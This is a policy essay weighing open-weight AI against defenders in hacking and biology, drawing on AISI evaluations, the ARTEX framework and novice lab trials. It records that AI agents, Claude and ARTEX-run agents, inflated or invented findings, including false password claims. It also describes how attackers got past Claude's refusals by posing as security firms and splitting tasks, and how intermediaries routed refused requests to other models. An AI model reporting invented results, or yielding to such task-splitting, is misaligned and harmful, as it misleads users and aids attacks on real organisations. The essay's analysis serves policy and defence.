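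### Getting the repair installed

Defenders have to install repairs as well as find and write them. Jennifer Roberts, an official at the US health research agency that helped to run DARPA's contest, said that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors (Infosecurity Magazine, *#DEFCON*). If AI cut the time needed to write a repair from two weeks to 45 minutes, but installing it still took 491 days, a hospital's total wait would fall by less than 3 per cent.

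A repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. In 2025, the NCSC said that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. A supplier that publishes many more repairs therefore protects the customers who install them promptly but may expose those who don't.

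Operators of power, water and medical equipment have good reasons for the delay. They often run heavily customised machines and struggle to test a repair before installing it, and some machines can't be repaired at all. The systems from DARPA's contest can check whether their own repairs work, which ought to help, but the teams have found these operators hard to persuade. Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive it had signed agreements with fewer than five. Some operators didn't understand how the AI would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission.

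Trail of Bits has done better with medical devices, where it works with the US health department and has helped fix many flaws. Even so, the slow uptake weakens the argument that wide access puts defenders ahead. The tools were already free, and operators mostly lacked time, permission or equipment that could be fixed. Open weights supply none of these, though they would help the smaller number of defenders who are ready to act but can't get a good model.

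### How quickly AI is getting better at attack

AISI measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It works out or estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it had revised the figure to 4.7 months by February 2026. At the first rate, the length grows slightly less than threefold in a year, and at the second it grows nearly sixfold.

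Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. It can no longer use its tasks to find out, because only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of those.

AISI also tests whether models can attack simulated networks from beginning to end. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three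 of ten. However, nobody was defending these networks, and AISI had deliberately built in the weaknesses.

AISI's next test, Zero Energy, was much harder. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with strong protections and no planted route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

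Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network's machines had automatic protection, but there were no security staff to notice an intruder. One of Windows' main defences was switched off, and the software was missing the latest patches. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. This makes the result weaker evidence of the models' ability to attack. It also shows how easily such mistakes happen, since AISI was trying to build a secure network and the NCSC had helped review the design. Proving every program on the network correct would not have caught the mistake.

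Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The security firm Irregular found a similar jump when it separately tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges built from real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34.

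An optimist can reply that all these tests measure attack, and that defenders can use the same skills on their own networks. AISI's engineers did this in July 2026, using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in their own research platform. For a company, $168 would be very cheap for a thorough attack on its own defences. But the company would need a version of the model that would carry out the attack, and it would still have to fix the weaknesses it found.

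### What attackers have actually used

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its own servers. A group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan.

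Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to help with such attacks. The attackers got round the refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the operation into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. But they could not hide the scale of their activity, which peaked at several operations a second. Over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, warned victims where appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It later improved its detection.

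The safeguard inside the model failed, and the monitoring on the developer's servers worked, though too late for some victims. With open weights, only the safeguard inside the model would have existed. The account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in looking vigilant, but it also includes unflattering details about Claude. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything.

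Attackers have also used open-weight models in real operations. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware from the Russian group APT28 that sent plain-language instructions to Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran the code it got back. A researcher at MITRE, an American research organisation, called the operation "fairly primitive" and thought it was a trial run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, not through the attackers' own copy.

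A much larger case began in the summer of 2026 with ARTEX, free software for testing the security of networks. It has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and gives it a target. ARTEX then splits the intrusion into tasks for several agents. In November the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, hospitals, energy companies and governments. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The FBI also said ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on many targets at once, as The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports.

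The FBI found that attackers mostly used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes weights, because they were capable, cheap and showed no visible guardrails when the attacker described the job as security testing. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A single real intrusion with ARTEX used about 1.4 billion input tokens, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. At the rates in AISI's test, that would cost very roughly $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.6.

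The attacks are still crude. The group in that intrusion targeted more than 200 organisations in less than a fortnight, but the security company CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside only nine of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports the security company Check Point's finding that agents running on ARTEX often fail and claim successes that never happened. Microsoft found that ARTEX uses familiar techniques and tools. A low success rate is not much comfort if attempts cost so little, because in the simple model of losses a tenfold rise in attempts does as much damage as a tenfold rise in skill.

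It is harder to say whether publishing the weights made these attacks possible. The FBI's findings, as reported, don't show which attackers ran a downloaded DeepSeek model and which paid for an online service. Some were clearly using services, because Amazon caught them stealing the keys that customers use to reach AI models and spending the stolen credit on further attacks. The attackers who stole data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions used a closed model, Claude, with ARTEX.

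So ARTEX shows that criminals will choose a cheap model with weak safeguards, which a company could offer without publishing its weights. Open weights matter more once a company tries to stop the misuse. If DeepSeek began to screen its customers as carefully as Anthropic does, attackers could move to another company that hosts the same model, or run it themselves. ARTEX's own withdrawal shows how little a developer can do after release. Its developer took it offline on 8 October, but Shivam notes in *ARTEX explained* that copies continued to circulate. By late November researchers had counted more than 130 variants, and both Chinese and North Korean state groups were using it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

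Defenders learned a lot about ARTEX without help from the models' developers. Amazon recorded the attackers' activity on decoy computers, and Check Point got into the databases of ten badly configured ARTEX control panels. Investigators can't count on every criminal making such mistakes.

### How long is the head start?

The length of any head start depends largely on how far open models trail closed ones. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report used outside data to put the general gap at four to eight months. For hacking, AISI ran its own tests, and in July 2026 its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

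The lower figure comes from short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher one comes from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI trusts the network comparison less because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The open models' safeguards hardly slowed the testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, they asked again a few times and it complied.

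The gap may have widened since, because neither open model was compared with Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which were much better than their predecessors. Soon afterwards, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. It beat GLM-5.2 but was a long way behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. It also helped to develop attacks without refusing.

If open-weight models still lag by four to seven months, one with roughly the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, should be available to download between January and April 2027. An organisation that installs patches in 60 to 90 days could be ready, but only if suppliers found the flaws and wrote the patches in the remaining one to five months. That is tight but possible with AI doing much of the searching. A hospital that takes 491 days would still be installing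 patches about nine months after the model became available, even if the lag were seven months.

Defenders must also start again with each new model, which may find flaws that the previous one missed. This is tolerable for a company that patches its browser every week, but much worse for an operator that can shut down its plant for maintenance only once a year and could still be fixing flaws found by a model from two generations earlier.

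In ABC Color's *ARTEX, la herramienta de IA que automatiza los ciberataques* (2026), Raveesh Mayya, a professor at New York University's business school, expects more attacks in the short term because many companies have unrepaired flaws. He thinks people will be much safer in the medium and long term if companies make the necessary investments now. That condition is difficult to meet because a hospital's failure to invest, for example, would mostly harm its patients.

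### What limiting Astra has achieved

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI says that, with suitable tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It therefore gives the full hacking abilities only to testers it has chosen, and everyone else gets a version with stricter filters. OpenAI made a similar distinction with GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after the Zero Energy result, OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that wider access to the riskier features requires an extra security review.

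The benefit to defenders is hard to measure so far. During OpenAI's own testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the maintainers. This is a good example of the head start working, since Chrome's automatic updates can deliver fixes to an enormous number of computers. But this was internal testing, so it doesn't show how much the chosen testers have done with their access.

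The filters have probably kept some attackers away. ARTEX can connect to OpenAI's models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly used DeepSeek's, partly because those lacked guardrails. An attacker who settles for a weaker model is presumably less dangerous. But cost was another reason they chose DeepSeek, and an attacker would have little reason to pay for Astra to break into a company that hasn't repaired a flaw from last year. It also isn't always clear who or what was behind an attack. In late November an AI-assisted attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions took many online benefits services down for days, and the government had not said who was responsible.

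Limited release also leaves out defenders who haven't been approved, as Hugging Face found in July when commercial models refused to help it. A small software project can use the free systems from DARPA's contest, but it needs OpenAI's approval to test itself with the kind of attack AISI ran for $168. Opponents of restriction are right that this is a drawback. OpenAI could reduce it by approving more people more quickly, without publishing the weights.

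Organisations that can't install repairs in time can best use the head start to disconnect systems. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised taking systems offline if their owners can't scan, repair or monitor them properly, and removing internet access from anything that doesn't need it. Haigh admitted that none of this advice was new. A hospital that needs 491 days to patch a scanner could disconnect it from the internet much sooner, if its staff know it is connected.

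## Does the evidence from biology favour defenders?

A hospital can protect a scanner it can't repair by disconnecting it from the internet, but it can't do the same for patients, who catch diseases from the people around them. If each infected person infects two others, a single case grows to a total of about 2,000 after ten rounds of infection and about two million after twenty.

A vaccine, unlike a virus, doesn't copy itself. People have to design it, test it, make millions of doses and inject them one person at a time. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the design was quick. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later, and American regulators authorised it in December. AI could hardly have shortened the design stage. It might shorten the other eleven months, for instance by weeding out bad candidates sooner, but researchers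 would still have to inject volunteers and wait to see who fell ill.

Even a disease that doesn't pass from person to person can cost defenders far more than it costs the attacker. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the anthrax letters posted in America in 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. The authorities put 32,000 people on preventive antibiotics and spent over $200 million decontaminating postal buildings.

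Defenders in biology therefore rely heavily on capable attackers being rare. Researchers can partly test whether AI will make such attackers more common.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They picked 77 at random to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

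The participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring liquids accurately to producing a harmless virus. Before being assigned to groups, everyone had four hours of training in using AI, as well as safety training. Nobody taught them laboratory techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones. The judges didn't know which group a sample came from.

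The researchers' main question, registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. The result is reassuring, and it is evidence against the assumption that a model with high scores in virology exams can coach a beginner through the work.

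But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The other measurements slightly favoured the group with AI, which did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The group with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

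Because successes were so rare, Hong and colleagues then added an analysis that pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success less likely. They estimated a probability of about 85 per cent that AI helped at all.

In the simple model of losses, if the number of attempts stays the same, multiplying the chance of success by 1.4 raises the expected loss by the same factor. That would be a modest change where attempts are rare. The trial couldn't show whether AI would lead more people to try, although participants with AI were more likely to start the tasks.

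The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. It was also harder in some ways, because participants had only four hours a day, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask another person for help. Two in five participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because the technology is advancing so quickly. The models anyone can download today are almost certainly better than the ones in the trial.

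### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

People who find the trial reassuring tend to attribute its results to participants' lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and that written instructions can't convey. This explanation fits the fact that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If it is right, a more capable chatbot wouldn't help the participants much either.

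In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and collaborated with the research organisation RAND. One of the tasks began with a choice of materials, which participants could make at a computer. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to complete the task, which made it look as though most had failed at the hands-on work.

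Many of the 56 had requested several materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 41 per cent succeeded, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56.

The AI had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Perhaps the 29 were also the more careful participants. Seventeen of them still failed, so practical skill did matter. But some of what stopped people in 2025 was a fault in the AI that developers have since fixed, which weakens the case for a permanent barrier.

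A second trial points the same way. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted. The AI alone often did better than the novices using it, so the novices weren't getting the most out of it.

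AI can already give a beginner answers as good as an expert's, but in 2025 it made little measurable difference to hands-on laboratory work. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that the need for laboratory skill offers less protection than people suppose, because the simplest ways of misusing biology need only basic skills. Another hands-on trial, with 2026 models, would do the most to settle the disagreement, but nobody appears to have published one.

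### The developers' thresholds

AI companies have to make a judgement before such a trial exists. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on its policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with potentially catastrophic results.

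OpenAI's High level, which gpt-oss stayed below even after hostile retraining, roughly corresponds to CB-1. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice to that extent.

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released the smaller Sonnet 5.5 on the same basis. This is partly a precaution, and it doesn't mean that anyone has watched a novice succeed. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, could give limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability, and that this is uncertain.

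Anthropic says that none of these models reaches CB-2, but in *Claude Fable 5*, its June 2026 assessment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

By then Anthropic had also reworded CB-2. The old wording covered help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new wording covers whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks like a higher bar, because a model could help a competent team a great deal without replacing the best specialists. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, adds that Anthropic's latest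 finding depends heavily on tests that people must carry out by hand. Such tests are slow, and outsiders would find them hard to repeat.

Anthropic can sell a model that it treats as CB-1 because it filters requests, which a company that publishes weights can't do. *CB Threat Models* records that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months in AI generally. If so, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview should have appeared between August and December 2026. The gap may well be wider in biology, but there is no good reason to expect it to last for many years.

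### Why have there been so few attacks?

The best argument for optimism is historical. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant problem. He suggests this may be because criminals can profit from hacking a bank but not from spreading a disease.

The record supports him. Textbooks and scientific papers have long been widely available, and the internet has made them easier to find. Scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*), but nobody has since caused an epidemic with an engineered pathogen. There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic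 AI, Pt. 1*. In enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek summary of an analysis in that newspaper, the Stanford biologist Drew Endy judges that today's chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk. He is more concerned about specialised models trained on genetic data, which can already design viable viruses that don't occur in nature.

Two explanations fit the record equally well. Hardly anybody may want to start an epidemic, or the people who want to may be unable to. Suppose one person in a million would start one if they could, and one in 10,000 could. In a world of eight billion, 8,000 people would be willing but on average fewer than one of them would be able, so the record would look the same as if nobody were willing. If AI raised the share of people who were able to one in 100, about 80 people would be both willing and able. These figures are invented, and people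 patient enough to learn the science may be much less likely than others to want a massacre.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried and failed to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It then killed people on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon. On the other hand, the FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory sent the anthrax letters. Cases like his suggest that AI would add little to the danger from people who are already experts.

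The requests that Anthropic caught in 2026 also came mostly from trained people. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, reports that in September the company disclosed five cases of research that might have supported biological weapons. One scientist wanted help with a grant application for work on making a virus spread more easily, and Anthropic found links to a military research institute. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't always distinguish weapons work from honest medical research, and it blocked the users without waiting to be certain.

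Zuckerberg's claim about compute is not very reassuring here, or about hostile states in general. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, made the general point to TIME in 2024 that not all large actors are benevolent.

The same disclosure has evidence for both sides of the argument about open weights. The scientist had reached Claude through an intermediary. When Claude refused a request, the intermediary automatically passed it to other models with looser safeguards. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator came back with new identities. An advocate of open weights can fairly conclude that one company's refusals achieve little while others are more permissive. But Anthropic's safeguards had some effect in another case, where they kept a researcher off its more capable models. The work went ahead on weaker ones, and Anthropic says its older models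 couldn't give a skilled user meaningful help.

### Controlling the materials

In the essay, Zuckerberg expects physical components to be easier to control than knowledge, so he wants governments to focus on limiting the production and distribution of harmful materials. This is probably the best biological argument for open weights. An attacker with perfect instructions still needs supplies, and has to buy many of them from companies that could refuse to sell.

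The most developed control of this kind is on synthetic DNA. Laboratories order it from specialist manufacturers, who can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. American companies did this voluntarily for many years. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA companies, signed an open letter asking Congress to make these checks compulsory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

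On 5 November the White House introduced rules on synthetic DNA that apply only to federally funded life-sciences research. Researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. Laboratory machines that make DNA must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

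The policy doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so it is unlikely to cover a terrorist. Many suppliers may screen every customer because they must screen some, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills before Congress would extend the rules to the whole market.

The policy also stops at the American border and doesn't cover the many machines already in laboratories, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. Endy calls the change real progress but doubts that the agency in charge will get enough money. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful about foreign suppliers, because those that want American customers may adopt American standards. Britain, the European Union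 and New Zealand are also working on their own rules.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. They include having more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and having 90 per cent correctly spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If four fifths of suppliers screened and nine tenths of those did it well, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would still get through about 28 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers were careless would succeed much more often, so another target is to keep that hard to find out.

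Screening does share one advantage of software, which is that a single fix can protect every supplier that installs it. In October 2025 researchers showed, in tests on a computer, that AI could redesign some proteins so that the screening programs no longer recognised them. According to Hindustan Times, the companies behind those programs had shipped fixes before the researchers published.

Controls on other materials look weaker. American border agents can seize suspicious biological samples but have no standard way to identify them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes their record as "defined more by luck than by design". In several places the authorities discovered unlicensed laboratories only by accident.

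Once people are ill, defence depends on how soon somebody notices and how quickly treatment reaches them. If cases double every three days, detecting an outbreak nine days earlier means an eighth as many cases when the response starts. AI may help with detection and vaccine design. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the aims of Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab include vaccine research and preventing misuse, and it has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would be worth spending anyway because natural epidemics need the same defences.

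### Changing course after a release

Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology than about anything else in the essay. He says the risk calls for "additional humility" because there are few historical precedents for judging how likely it is. He wants laboratories to keep reducing the biological risks in their models, and regulators to approve new treatments faster. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy to appropriately mitigate the risk".

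This policy is workable for a closed model. If police found that somebody had planned an attack with Muse Wonder, Meta could change the model that afternoon. But it couldn't change the copies of Muse Glimmer that people have already downloaded, and withholding its next model wouldn't stop another attacker from using those copies.

A defender of Zuckerberg could say that the first example might well be small. Police might arrest a plotter before he had made anything, or an attack might fail, as Aum Shinrikyo's did. Governments could then tighten the physical controls, which work without recalling any weights. That is a fair reading of his plan, and perhaps the one he intends. But the controls take a long time to build. The White House issued its DNA policy 15 months after the deadline in the President's order, and the policy won't be in full force until October 2027, a year after Meta released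 Muse Spark Open.

People might also fail to recognise the first example. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later found that the victims had been downwind of a military plant. Even if the authorities identified an attacker, they might not learn that a model had helped, because the developer of a downloaded model gets no record of what people ask it. Anthropic could describe its five cases only because the requests had passed through its servers.

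The small number of precedents is also a poor reason to wait for examples, because the first could do enormous harm. The evidence would have to come before a model's release. OpenAI's hostile retraining of gpt-oss was one way to get it, and removing the most dangerous material from the training data can lower the risk further. If Meta found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, Zuckerberg's wish to keep the power to adjust would be a reason not to publish its weights.

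## Do the conclusions against regulation depend on defenders winning?

Suppose defenders can cope with AI-assisted hacking, fraud and spam but not with an engineered disease. The claim that wide access favours defenders would then hold in most fields but fail in one. Opponents of regulation would still have other arguments, several of which don't depend on defenders winning.

| Argument against restriction | If defence fails in one field | What people would then have to weigh |
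|---|---|---|
| Defenders will prevail | Fails in that field, holds elsewhere | Whether that field needs its own rules |
| Restriction concentrates power | Survives | The power a particular rule would concentrate against the harm it would prevent |
| The weights will spread anyway | Survives, but only as a reason to expect delay instead of prevention | What a delay is worth |
| China would lead | Survives, though weakly for harms that would hit China too | The cost of falling behind against the cost of the harm |
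| Delay costs lives | Survives | Deaths from delay against deaths from attacks |
| Incumbents would capture the rules | Survives | The cost of badly written rules against the cost of having none |
| The marginal risk is unproven | Fails once somebody demonstrates the harm | Who should have to prove what in the meantime |

People who argue that defenders will prevail deny that misuse will do great damage, and those who make the marginal-risk argument doubt it. Someone who relies on any of the other five arguments can accept that a published model might help start an epidemic and still oppose restriction, if they think restriction would be worse. They then have to say how much worse, and which kind of restriction they mean.

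### The arguments that survive

Zuckerberg writes in Meta's essay that restricting what people can do with AI leads towards centralisation and a lack of checks. The risk of an epidemic doesn't make that less true. In 2026, for example, an American government order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for every customer. The government reversed the order, but Lawfare argues that users around the world had already lost trust that would be hard to repair. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Canada's 2026 AI strategy also presents open models as an alternative to depending on a few proprietary systems, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026).

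How much power a restriction concentrates depends on what it restricts. If everybody needed a government licence to use a capable model, officials could punish their critics by refusing them licences. If developers only had to leave detailed virology out of the models they publish, people could still download models for everything else, and it is hard to see how anyone could use that rule to become a tyrant. An epidemic could also concentrate power, since frightened people tend to accept emergency powers. So even somebody who fears the state above all has a reason to want working defences against disease.

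The argument that weights will spread anyway is strongest against a permanent ban, but a delay can still be worth having. Suppose once a model is public, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody will use it to cause a catastrophe. Keeping it private for nine months would avoid a risk of about 1.5 per cent, even if defenders made no use of the time.

Governments can also lengthen the delay without banning any release. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap for Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could grow to nine months. This is partly because the United States has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent restricted chips to Chinese developers, and partly because American companies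 have got better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

People who worry about China compare countries. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, warns that fear of open models is ceding ground to China. It notes that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. A Brookings article adds that calls to restrict Chinese open models typically cite national security threats with little or no evidence.

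Zuckerberg thinks that falling behind another country in AI overall would almost certainly be a larger and longer-lasting national security problem than any specific issue. He may be right about a wave of bank fraud. His claim is harder to believe for a disease that killed millions, because it would spread to both countries and both governments would want to prevent it.

He also qualifies his argument, writing that taking more time over new risks may be safer if American laboratories get more than a few months ahead. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI report that put one recent Chinese model six to seven months behind an American one. By his reasoning, American companies could probably have accepted some delay in late 2026.

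Fear of China can also support restriction. According to Just Security, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded that the ENFORCE Act was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands". The Act could in effect have stopped American developers from releasing weights.

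Andreessen's argument that delay causes deaths also holds if defenders don't win, but it then depends on comparing those deaths with the deaths a delay might prevent. Suppose that slowing all AI by a year would cause 100,000 deaths, and that an engineered epidemic would kill ten million people. The delay would save lives overall only if it cut the chance of the epidemic by more than one percentage point, which is a large reduction to expect from a delay.

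Suppose instead that the rule only keeps one model's weights private for six months, while doctors and researchers go on using the model through its developer. If that led to 1,000 deaths, the rule would need to cut the chance of the epidemic by only a hundredth of a percentage point to save as many lives, on average, as it lost. The figures are invented, but the two rules clearly do very different amounts of harm, and Andreessen's argument is much stronger against the broad one. His word "murder" doesn't help to choose between them, because deaths caused by a reckless release would matter just as much.

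The fear of regulatory capture does not depend on defenders winning. Andreessen told Fortune (2023) that the large companies were lobbying for protection from open source as well as from startups. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would make the largest AI companies submit to independent audits, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Both companies mostly sell closed models, so their positions are roughly what Andreessen would have predicted.

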